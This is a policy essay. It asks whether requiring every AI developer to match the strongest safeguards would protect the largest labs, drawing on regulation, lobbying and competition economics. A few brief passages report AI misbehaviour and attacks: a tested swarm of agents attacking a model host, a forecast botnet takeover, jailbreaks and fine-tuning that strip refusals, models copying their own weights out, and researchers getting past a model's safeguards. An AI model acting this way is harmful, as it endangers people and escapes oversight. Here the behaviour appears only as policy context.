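# Would requiring every AI developer to match the strongest safeguards protect the largest labs from competition?

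## What would it mean to require every developer to match the strongest safeguards?

A leading-practice requirement is a legal duty on every covered developer of artificial intelligence (AI) to match the strongest safeguard that any developer has put into use. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of an AI system causing severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or launch a cyberattack on a hospital network. The duty would fall mainly on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies adopted many of their safeguards voluntarily, and some have done more than others.

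The usual objection is that such a requirement would protect the largest labs from competition. A fixed cost is about the same whatever the developer's size or sales, so it weighs more on a small firm than on a large one. A barrier to entry is an obstacle that a newcomer has to clear before it can compete with established firms (incumbents). A regulatory moat is a legal requirement that shields incumbents because newcomers find it harder to meet. The engineer Provos (2026) argues in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* that the moat appears once the law requires developers to have an incumbent's existing safety apparatus before they can release a model. How far a leading-practice requirement would create a moat depends on exactly what it obliges a developer to do.

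### What the safeguards are

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models, and the European Commission appointed independent experts to explain how a company might meet them. The resulting *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of safeguard in detail.

Misuse filters are meant to stop a model from giving users harmful answers. A developer can screen what users type and what the model returns, train the model to refuse certain requests, clean the training data, or open the model only to vetted users at first. Under the Code, these measures should hold up under attack. An attacker can jailbreak the model by wording a request to get around its refusals, or fine-tune it, which means retraining it a little, to remove them.

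Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without its filters. So developers encrypt the weights, keep a register of every device that holds a copy, limit and vet the staff who can reach them, and isolate the model so that it cannot copy its own weights out. Each company that signs the Code has to state which attackers its security should withstand. These include outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. These measures make no sense for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and the security duties end when the weights are published.

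Testing measures what the model could do if someone misused it. Evaluators use question sets, simulated tasks and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. They may also run uplift studies, which measure how much the model helps a person with a dangerous task. A model that fails under mild prompting may succeed under determined prompting, so the Code calls for testers to match the effort of a real attacker and to work on the version with the fewest restrictions. It gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations.

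Outside evaluators, who are financially and managerially independent of the developer, do some of that testing. Signatories must arrange outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already found safe, or unless they make an early and genuine search and find nobody qualified.

Developers differ a good deal in how much of this they do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and codes up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2025 index that found only three of seven firms reporting substantive testing for capabilities linked to biological or cyber terrorism. Such indexes grade what companies disclose, so a company that discloses little may do more than its score suggests. Developers still differ, though, so whoever sets a benchmark has to choose which level of practice to require.

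### Leading practice and typical practice

The alternative to a leading-practice requirement is a typical-practice benchmark, which compares a developer with what most of the industry does. Three hypothetical developers illustrate the difference: Alder has strong safeguards, Birch has middling ones and Cedar has weak ones.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters | Screens requests and answers | Screens answers only | Relies on trained refusals |
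| Security of weights | Encryption, and access for 20 vetted staff | Encryption, and access for 300 staff | Ordinary office IT security |
| Testing | Six weeks, with determined attackers | Two weeks, in-house | One day of automated questions |
| Outside evaluation | Two evaluators with deep access | One evaluator with brief access | None |
| Typical practice demands | Nothing new | Nothing new | A rise to Birch's level |
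| Leading practice demands | Nothing new | A rise to Alder's level | A rise to Alder's level |

Two of the three developers do at least as much as Birch, so Birch sets the typical level. Alder is well above that level and could cut its safeguards back to match Birch's without breaking any rule. Under a leading-practice requirement, Birch is in breach until it matches Alder, even though its safeguards are typical of the industry, and Cedar has to improve the most.

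The example assumes that Alder leads on every safeguard. Suppose instead that Birch, which is average on every other safeguard, is the first to let an outside evaluator read its internal training records. If the law compares safeguards one at a time, Alder must now do the same, and the combined requirements are stricter than any single company has ever put into practice. If the law compares companies as wholes, Alder remains the standard and has no new duty. A duty to match "the strongest safeguard that any developer has put into use" suggests the first reading, which is more demanding.

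The two benchmarks also change differently over time. Typical practice shifts when most companies change what they do, and it can get weaker. This is a real possibility, since Iskandar Haykel and Bradford Kimball accuse each of the three leading developers of having walked back or worked around its own safety commitments within two years, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the American advocacy group ARI. Leading practice rises as soon as one company adopts something better. The drafters of a law would have to decide whether it falls again when that company drops the measure.

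They would also have to say what "strongest" means. A filter that blocks every question about viruses stops more attackers than a selective one, but also more vaccine researchers. The EU Code treats the selective filter as the greater technical achievement, and would credit a developer that reaches an equal or better result by cheaper means. Under that approach, Birch would have to match Alder's results but could choose its own methods.

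### A "state of the art" clause

Alder's good habits create a duty for Birch only if the law provides for one, which it can do in four ways: a clause that demands the "state of the art", a test of what is reasonably practicable, a court's judgment of reasonable care, or a statute that copies one company's safety programme.

The EU Code at least partly takes the state-of-the-art route. Its glossary, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines "best practice" as what providers of the most advanced models accept among themselves as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice".

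The Code is strictest about how signatories assess a model's risks, and leaves more room for judgment about how they reduce them. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods when they test a model, work out how it might cause harm, and estimate how likely and how bad the harm would be. But misuse filters need only be "appropriate", and the security of the weights need only be "adequate" to hold off the attackers the developer has named. An introductory recital narrows this gap: appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless something less advanced can conclusively rule the risk out. The Code also lists specific security measures, and a signatory that departs from one must achieve the same end another way.

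In testing, this comes close to matching the leader. If Alder's six weeks of determined attack are the forefront of the field, Birch's two weeks of in-house testing would not be enough. But the forefront can also lie outside the companies. If a university group publishes a better test than Alder's, Alder is behind too. And if Alder keeps its method secret and nobody outside can confirm that it works, the method may not count as the forefront, so Birch may not have to match it.

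Neither the Act nor the Code sets out how to decide such cases. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a memo the policy group wrote with Oxford researchers, proposes that the wider expert community should settle what counts as state of the art, with the EU's AI Office assessing the claims. A measure would qualify if other developers could feasibly adopt it, its burden were proportionate to its effect, and outsiders could verify it. The second condition matters most for competition because it would let the AI Office reject a leading developer's safeguard that is very burdensome and achieves little. This is only a proposal, and the AI Office could interpret "state of the art" more strictly.

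The Code is also voluntary. It is one way to show compliance with the AI Act, whose duties bind developers whether or not they sign the Code. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the safety chapter, and they allowed simpler reporting for small firms.

### Reasonable practicability and reasonable care

British workplace law reaches a similar result by weighing costs. An employer must reduce a risk so far as is "reasonably practicable", meaning it must act unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Inspectors judge this against good practice in the industry. If the same test applied to AI, Birch could not argue that a filter is impossible once Alder runs one in daily service, and Alder's spending would give some idea of the price. To avoid adopting one, Birch would have to show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction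 in risk.

This test would not make every new safeguard compulsory. A safeguard becomes good practice only when the authorities recognise it as a sound standard, and one company's experiment may take years to reach that point or may never reach it. The test also weighs a safeguard's cost against the risk, regardless of whether a particular firm can afford it. Neither the EU Code nor the California statute described below is based on this test.

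Courts judge reasonable care after someone suffers harm and sues, by asking what a reasonable developer would have done in the defendant's place. Common practice in the industry counts as evidence but does not settle the case, since a whole industry can be careless. Someone injured through Cedar's model could point to Birch to show that Cedar fell below the ordinary standard, and to Alder to show that something better was available, though the court might not accept the comparison with Alder. This is the least predictable of the four routes for a developer, because nobody learns exactly what the standard was until a judge or jury has applied it.

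### Statutes modelled on company practice

A legislature can also write into law what a company already does. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is a mild case. According to the statute's findings (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice by voluntarily writing and publishing them. The law makes this compulsory for large frontier developers. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

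The law requires a large developer to have a framework but lets the developer decide most of what goes into it. The developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a document describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including testing thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and the use of outside assessors. Another is the incorporation of "industry-consensus best practices", so a developer has to explain its approach to best practice but does not have to follow it. The law mentions best practice only one other time, in relation to the quality of public disclosures, where matching it is "encouraged, but not required".

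Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, reads the two state laws similarly. Neither explicitly requires any particular test, and only California's encourages testing. California can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required developers to hire an outside evaluator, but legislators removed that requirement before passage, according to CSIS. Illinois kept such a requirement in its law, SB 315.

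SB 53 requires a developer to publish its own framework and follow it, but not to match any other developer. The EU Code holds signatories to an outside standard for testing and risk analysis that will often be at least as high as the leader's, though it doesn't name a leader to match either. If Cedar were large enough for SB 53 to apply, it could probably comply by publishing an honest account of its trained refusals, its office IT security and its one day of testing, and following it. The same document would fail under the EU Code, most obviously because of Cedar's brief testing and lack of an outside evaluator.

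Newer American proposals follow company practice more closely. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) asks governments to require a published safety framework, a risk report every six months, a review by an independent evaluator and a security programme "scaled to the consequences of compromise". Anthropic already publishes such documents about its own models, which makes Provos uneasy. The proposal would hold models of equal capability to the same standards, without requiring rivals to copy Anthropic's filters or security. Under one option, an agency could seek fines or a halt to new releases if a model still posed a significant risk of catastrophe with its safeguards running. Developers would get no immunity from state lawsuits, so a court could still find that reasonable care required more than the statute did. OpenAI's own blueprint, published on June 2, 2026, would write the California,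 New York and Illinois laws into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

In the ARI piece, Haykel and Kimball go further and claim that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. This is accurate for SB 53. It is less accurate for the EU Code, whose signatories promise to hold a model back unless its risks are acceptable, though each company writes its own definition of "acceptable" and then defends it to the AI Office. Haykel and Kimball also leave out the option in Anthropic's proposal that would let an agency act against a model whose remaining risk is too high.

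## What is the charge, and how would the barrier form?

Niels Provos made the charge most fully in July 2026, a month after Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework. He points out that Anthropic already pays for safety teams, lawyers, evaluators, lobbyists and long public reports on its models. As long as the law leaves these optional, a rival can save money by doing without them. If the law made them a condition of releasing a model, the rival would have to add them while Anthropic already had them, and the spending that had put Anthropic at a disadvantage would instead protect it from competition.

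He expects approved evaluators, law firms and compliance vendors to gain too. Customers would pay more, because cheaper products would reach them late or not at all. When he wrote, Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model GLM 5.2, charged $1.40 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input, while Anthropic charged $10 for its Fable 5.

Provos also sees significance in the order of events. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy to separate the safeguards it would pursue alone from stronger ones that it thought needed action by the whole industry or by governments. The framework would provide that government action. In the meantime, he argues, Anthropic can keep building larger models.

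### What Anthropic's framework would require

Anthropic wants developers to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A covered developer would publish a summary of the results. It would also publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and tests, whenever it released a materially more capable model or began selling a comparable one under weaker safeguards. Every year it would certify that it had followed its own safety framework, and it would report critical incidents to the government within 15 days of discovering them.

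Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to hire at least one qualified outside evaluator. The evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, get access to its most capable models and question the company. It would then state in a published review whether it agrees with the developer's estimate of each risk. Anthropic concedes that a mature market of such evaluators does not exist yet. That could affect competition, since a handful of busy evaluators might well serve their existing clients first.

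The developer would also hire people to attack its own systems, and would tell the government what kinds of weakness they found. Security need only be "scaled to the consequences of compromise", so the required level of protection depends on the damage a thief could do with the model. A company whose model could help design a pathogen would need heavy protection even if no rival had any. If its model were less dangerous, a company could use much weaker protection than Anthropic uses for its own models.

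So Provos's description only partly fits the framework. The framework prescribes kinds of work that closely resemble what Anthropic already does, so Anthropic's compliance cost (the spending that a legal duty adds to what a company would have spent anyway) would be small. But the framework does not require anyone to reach Anthropic's level. A leading-practice requirement would set the level as well as the kind of work, so the charge applies more strongly to it.

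Provos warns that the framework could end in a court-enforced veto over new models. Anthropic offers the power to halt releases only as an option, and in the version with the tightest limits, an agency would have to go to court over one of a short list of violations. Provos does not make the point, but a halt would hurt a newcomer more than an established firm, because the established firm can usually keep selling its previous model while the newcomer may have nothing else to sell.

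He concedes that the framework spares small labs, because it covers only developers with very large revenues or research budgets. He worries instead about a well-funded challenger, which would come under the framework at about the time it became a serious threat to the leaders.

### Amodei's two essays

The argument turned to a new proposal on September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons. AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, which has sharply sped up progress. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's software agents that was being tested attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet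 through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He does not explain how he arrived at that forecast, as the Italian newspaper Il Foglio complained in *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026).

He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would first embed outside evaluators, with roughly the access of an employee, to check that it keeps its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law would otherwise prevent this. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

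Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators at once, then called on governments to make other frontier companies do the same. This is the closest thing so far to a real-world leading-practice requirement. It also shows that the leader's practice can be hard to define. According to thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, the companies have since let evaluators in but have not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. A rival told to match the leader would want to know whether to match what the leader promised or what it actually does.

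The second essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), turned the programme into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Companies would have to assess the risks before they trained a new frontier model or used it internally, which is earlier than most existing rules require. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release or even a training run. The pacing principle would make companies meet safety thresholds before they advanced their models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

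The speed limit differs from the rest because it falls on whoever is ahead. A company that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later ones. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that applying the wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, with wide uncertainty. If followers could go on using their weaker models for research, the wait would give them time to catch up rather than protect the leader. If it held them back equally, everyone would slow down and the ranking would stay the same.

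### Capture, cartel and conflict of interest

In October 2025, a year before the essays appeared, White House AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, the steering of public rules toward a private interest. He wrote on X that the company was pursuing capture "based on fear-mongering" and was mainly to blame for a wave of state laws that hurt start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported for Bloomberg in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

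Sacks answered the September essay within a day, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic hold a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frighten them. He saw no need to suspend antitrust law, or for an approval process that overrides product liability, the rule that makes a company pay for harm its product causes. He also saw no reason for evaluators close to Anthropic to police competitors who are not even at the frontier.

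The commentator Erick Erickson took up the theme in a Townhall column the following week, and disclosed at the end that Anthropic's model, Claude, had written nearly all of it. The column's economic argument is that audits are fixed costs, which a large company can absorb easily and a start-up cannot. Erickson argues that liability would be fairer because it grows with what a product does, and adds that Amodei never mentions liability in his essay.

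That last complaint is weaker now. In a passage of the November essay that thezvi quotes, Amodei writes that AI regulation should not weaken existing liability and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. Anthropic's framework had taken the same position in June. Erickson also does not mention that a small company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit over a catastrophe may restrain it less than it would restrain a rich one.

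Another worry is who would evaluate the developers. Sacks objects that METR, the nonprofit that Amodei named as a suitable evaluator, has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece on the November essay, make the same complaint. If they are right, a challenger could pay for every safeguard and still fail because the evaluator favors the incumbent. Neither Sacks nor Erickson cites a case in which METR treated one of Anthropic's rivals more harshly than Anthropic. The framework offers some protection against bias. Evaluators would have to certify their independence and might have to disclose their funding and shareholdings. A common industry fund could pay them, and the government could assign the best of them to developers at random.

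Max von Thun directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly. In an interview for Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he said that many people in the industry sincerely hold their views on safety, but that governments should not let the companies form "a safety cartel". He does not oppose strict rules, and points to the EU's AI Act as a better model because people outside the largest companies helped to shape it. His objection applies more strongly to a leading-practice requirement than to the Act, because such a requirement makes the leader's own conduct the standard.

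The critics disagree about how strong the leaders are. Sacks calls them a duopoly and notes their claim that their lead is widening. Von Thun thinks they are vulnerable and lack "huge moats", and Erickson says that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months and would catch up if Washington did nothing. Companies have little need for a legal barrier while their lead is growing, and a strong reason to want one when it is shrinking. But a shrinking lead implies that challengers can already build nearly equal models, and it is less obvious that the cost of an audit would stop them.

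### The economic theory

The economist George Stigler set out the general suspicion in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as something industries seek in exchange for votes and money. A few large firms each have a lot at stake and can organise easily, while millions of customers each lose a little and mostly do not notice. An industry that succeeds may get subsidies, fixed prices, barriers to entry or restrictions on substitutes for its product. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* applies Stigler's paper to Amodei's essay and repeats the paper's best-known claim, that industries "as a rule" acquire the regulation that governs them.

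Il Foglio makes a similar argument from lobbying figures. Companies and other groups reported spending $5.3 billion on lobbying the American federal government in 2025, one and a half times the combined budgets of four of the main market regulators, and Il Foglio concludes that nobody spends so much to get fewer rules. That does not follow, because a company can spend heavily to defeat a rule, win a subsidy or block a rival's lobbyists, and the total does not show which of these the money was for.

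Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, added in 1983 that interested parties seldom win alone. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public, while the bootleggers quietly profited. *Il Foglio* says Amodei plays both roles. The comparison explains why a law might pass, but it doesn't settle whether the moral argument for the law is right.

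Steven Salop and David Scheffman described the mechanism more exactly in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm can profit from a burden that falls on itself, provided that it falls harder on its competitors. Suppose a new safeguard adds 10 cents to the leader's cost of each unit it sells and 40 cents to its rivals' cost. The rivals put up their prices, and the market price rises by 30 cents. The leader now earns 20 cents more on every unit. If it sells a billion units a year, that is worth $200 million, less whatever it loses because customers buy less at the higher price. In general the change in profit is roughly

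units sold × (rise in price − rise in the leader's own cost per unit)

and the scheme pays whenever the price rises by more than the leader's own cost.

This account fits some AI safeguards better than others. A misuse filter that checks every answer adds to the cost of every answer, so it can push up prices in the way Salop and Scheffman describe. A risk report costs the same whether the company sells a million answers or a trillion. A rival that has already paid for the report has no new reason to raise its price, because the next answer costs no more to produce. Fixed costs, such as Erickson's audits, protect incumbents differently. Firms that cannot cover them leave the market or never enter, so those that remain face less competition.

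### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a safeguard costs every developer a flat $50 million a year plus 1% of its annual budget. The flat cost would take up a larger share of a smaller developer's budget.

| Annual budget | Flat cost | 1% of budget | Total cost | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 million | $50 million | $2.5 million | $52.5 million | 21% |
| $2 billion | $50 million | $20 million | $70 million | 3.5% |
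| $25 billion | $50 million | $250 million | $300 million | 1.2% |

The largest developer pays almost six times as many dollars as the smallest, but a much smaller share of its budget. With the budget B in millions of dollars, the share is 50/B + 1%. The 1% is the same for everyone, so the differences between developers come entirely from the flat $50 million. The smallest developer's share is 19.8 percentage points higher than the largest's, and the middle developer's is 2.3 points higher.

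How much 2.3 points matter is debatable. The largest developer outspends the middle one by more than twelve to one before either buys a safeguard, and investors who will put up $2 billion can probably find another $70 million. The smallest developer, however, would lose a fifth of its budget and might not survive. But a company with $250 million a year may be too small to train a frontier model even without the safeguard.

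Costs also add up. If the law required ten such safeguards, they would cost the largest developer 12% of its budget, the middle one 35%, and the smallest more than twice its entire budget. A requirement to match the best version of each safeguard found at any company could impose costs this high even if each safeguard looked reasonable on its own.

### What changes when the leader sets the standard

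Under an ordinary rule, a company that wants to burden its rivals has to persuade a legislature or a regulator, but under a leading-practice requirement it could burden them by changing its own conduct. Suppose Alder, the company with the strongest safeguards in the earlier example, has a budget of $25 billion, and Birch, which has middling ones, has $2 billion. Alder adopts a new security measure that costs $100 million a year regardless of a company's size. This takes 0.4% of Alder's budget and, once the law obliges Birch to follow, 5% of Birch's. Alder gains overall if Birch's difficulties bring Alder more than $100 million a year in extra profit, even if the measure hardly reduces the risk.

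Alder could also pick the measures that suit it. If it owns its data centres and Birch rents space in someone else's, a rule that frontier models must run in buildings with no other tenants would cost Alder little but might force Birch to build its own. Regulators could stop the most blatant of these moves by refusing to recognise measures whose burden is out of proportion to their effect, as The Future Society proposes for the EU's "state of the art" standard. But they would need to estimate that effect, and would often depend on Alder for the data.

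The same rule can make a leader hold back a good safeguard. Without the rule, Alder could try a $30 million monitoring system for a year and drop it if it proved useless. If the standard rises with every adoption and never falls, a year's trial may become a permanent duty, so Alder may decide against the trial. Economists who studied Soviet planning called this the ratchet effect. Factory managers held down their output in a good year because planners would make the higher output next year's target. A company might also keep its most ambitious practices out of the documents that regulators read. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic already has two separate documents, a compliance framework written for California's SB 53 and its own safety policy.

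Amodei's theory of a "Race to the Top" suggests another reason to hold back. He hopes that responsible practices will spread because they benefit the companies that adopt them. He says Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of some practice that other companies lacked. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and those companies then take an interest. If he is right, a company can gain from constraining itself before the state imposes the same constraint on everyone, contrary to what *Il Foglio* claims. But a leading-practice requirement would weaken this incentive, because rivals would have to adopt the practice anyway and it would no longer set Anthropic apart to recruits.

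Which tendency would be stronger probably depends on the company. A company that is much larger than its rivals and sure of what a measure costs has reason to adopt it, because the rule would then force its rivals to adopt it too. A company with rivals of its own size gains no advantage over them from a cost they all share, and it has reason to wait if it is unsure about the measure. No AI law yet bases its requirements purely on what the leading developer does, so both effects remain predictions.

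### Five conditions for a moat

The worked example suggests that a safety rule shuts companies out only if five conditions all hold, though each can hold to a greater or lesser degree. The cost of complying must be large for entrants, and it must not be lower for smaller companies. The rule must apply to entrants, and they must have no cheap way to copy the safeguard. Finally, the other costs of entry must not be far larger than the cost of complying.

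"Large" means large relative to the entrant's budget. A flat cost of $500,000 would take 0.2% of the smallest developer's money, which is too little to be a barrier. A delay could also be a barrier. Mozilla estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware, so a six-week test before release would equal about a third of that lag. Established companies would also have to wait, but they could sell their existing models in the meantime.

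Rules differ widely in how much their cost depends on a company's size. If the safeguard's whole cost were 1.2% of each developer's budget, all three would bear the same proportional burden. Anthropic's framework combines fixed costs with costs that grow with the company. A risk report takes a small developer about as much work as a large one, while fines rise with worldwide revenue. Security costs fall between the two, because a company needs more protection as it adds staff and computers but has to design its security system only once, whatever its size.

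If a rule exempts a company, its other requirements don't matter to that company. In the example, a law that exempted developers with budgets under $1 billion would cut the smallest company's burden from 21% to nothing. Both leading companies say they want a narrow scope. OpenAI would apply national rules only to the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. It would spare start-ups, small developers and researchers the same burdens, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). *The American Conservative* predicts that the rules will "strangle new companies in the cradle", which is hard to reconcile with an exemption for start-ups. Provos's well-funded challenger is a better example of a company the rules could hold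 back, because it would lose the exemption just as it began to threaten the leaders.

The first company to build a safeguard pays for the failed attempts, but followers may get it for much less if that company publishes the method or someone sells it as a service. In the example, reducing the flat cost from $50 million to $5 million lowers the smallest developer's burden from 21% to 3%, and the middle one's from 3.5% to 1.25%. Amodei says that other companies could adopt safety techniques once their inventors publish them. That is plausible for a filter or a test, but less plausible for an experienced security team, which a newcomer has to hire in competition with the incumbents.

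A challenger that must spend billions on computing power and scarce researchers will seldom be kept out by a safeguard that adds 3% to its costs. This becomes less true as training gets cheaper. If a new method let someone build a frontier model for $200 million, a fixed safeguard cost of $50 million would raise the cost of entry by 25%.

### Motive and effect

Provos makes his charge without accusing Anthropic of bad faith. A rule that burdens cheap substitutes protects the leader's margins, he writes, "whatever mix of safety conviction and commercial interest produced it". None of the conditions above depends on motive either. Many other critics do argue from motive, but the lobbying record is more mixed than they acknowledge.

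OpenAI has changed course more than once. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI systems, but said new rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source projects. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits for models that cost more than $100 million to train. It argued that such rules belonged at the federal level and that the bill would drive talent out of the state. Few start-ups could have afforded to train a model that large, so the bill would have created a fairly good legal barrier around the frontier, if that was OpenAI's aim. The governor vetoed the bill the next month.

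On September 9, 2026, OpenAI again called for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, security and incident reports. It also backed four California bills, some of which it had previously declined to endorse, and said that a recent jump in AI capabilities had changed its mind, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Other explanations are possible, since its agents had just caused a series of public embarrassments and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

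Anthropic has been steadier. In 2023 Amodei asked the Senate for a testing and auditing regime. In June 2025 he wrote in the *New York Times* that federal law should require developers to disclose how they test their models. He pointed out that Anthropic already did so and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. A critic will notice that such a law would have placed almost no new burden on Anthropic. Amodei argued that companies might stop disclosing as their models grew more powerful and the commercial incentives changed, a concern that would apply to Anthropic too.

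Provos gives a sharper example of a developer making convenient claims. When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in 2026, it called the model's skill at finding software flaws a watershed that required urgent action. Two months later, export controls briefly forced two of its newer models offline after Amazon researchers got past the safeguards of one of them. Anthropic then stressed that less capable models could reproduce what the researchers had found. Both statements may be true, since they concern different findings, but each time the company emphasised the facts that helped it.

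*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and three colleagues, draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts, who chiefly feared the opposite kind of capture. They worried that industry influence would leave the United States with no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favour some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting, the power to decide which problems politicians discuss, as a channel of influence, and 13 named advocacy. These are the opinions of a small group and don't measure how often capture happens, but they show that "regulatory capture" can describe a law that is too weak as well as one that is too strong.

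A legislator should conclude very little from a company's request for a law that would hurt its rivals. If the company would back the law whether or not it made the public safer, its support is not evidence about safety, and the legislator should judge the law as if the company had kept quiet. Neither a leading lab head's fear of the danger nor his stake in the law settles whether the danger is real. For example, smoke alarms warn people of fires even though their manufacturers profit from laws that require them in every house.

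Support is better evidence of sincerity when it disadvantages the supporter. Amodei's insistence that companies remain open to lawsuits is evidence of this kind. Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators before any law required it is weaker evidence, because *Il Foglio* reads it as the first step in raising rivals' costs, and the facts fit both readings. The critics also have interests, so their arguments deserve the same treatment as Amodei's. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Provos writes open-source software that he runs on models that include open-weight ones.

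Motive does matter where outsiders cannot check the facts. "I don't see what you see in the lab," Sacks wrote to Amodei and Altman, and a company's account of its own unreleased models deserves less trust until someone independent has examined them. Motive is also a reason to read closely the clauses that determine which companies the law covers, who may act as an evaluator, and whose safeguard counts as the strongest.

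## Did stricter rules entrench large firms in other industries?

Economists have studied whether older laws protected large firms from competition, including Europe's data-protection law, American air-pollution rules and American regulation in general. They have measured market shares, the number of new entrants, and compliance costs for firms of different sizes, and a law can change one of these without changing the others.

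### Website suppliers after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect on May 25, 2018. It limits what firms may do with personal data, and fines can reach 4% of a firm's worldwide revenue. Websites rely on outside suppliers to sell advertising, count visitors and play videos, and many of these suppliers receive data about the reader. Websites could therefore quickly reduce their legal risk by using fewer suppliers.

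Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked which suppliers the websites dropped. They used software that appeared to be a visitor from France to open the home pages of more than 27,000 popular sites 14 times between May and December 2018, and recorded every outside company each page contacted. The average site used 14.5 suppliers in the two days before the law took effect and 12.4 a week after, a fall of about 15%.

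The small suppliers lost the most. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competing one, then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Google also lost customers, but more slowly than its competitors did. The share of sites using its visitor-counting service fell from 78% to 72%.

The economists measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. Four firms with 25% each give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. A supplier's market share here is its share of all links between websites and suppliers. The index for the whole industry rose from 146 to 171 in a week, or 17%. For advertising suppliers it rose from 348 to 436, or 25%. American merger regulators pay attention to increases of about 100 points, close to the 88-point increase for advertising suppliers.

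The index rose by about 25 points both among sites that used a consent tool and among those that did not. This suggests that the rise did not come from consent pop-ups, which theorists had expected to help big companies because people agree more readily to share data with a name they know. Website operators seem to have preferred the large suppliers, perhaps because their products were better or because they seemed legally safer. If legal safety was the reason, a small supplier could have lost business even if compliance cost it very little.

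The effect mostly faded. By December 2018 the concentration index for the whole industry was less than 1% above its starting level, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. One explanation is that the market adjusted. Another is that websites became less careful when they saw no penalties. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020. If the second explanation is right, a law with real enforcement might have had a more lasting effect.

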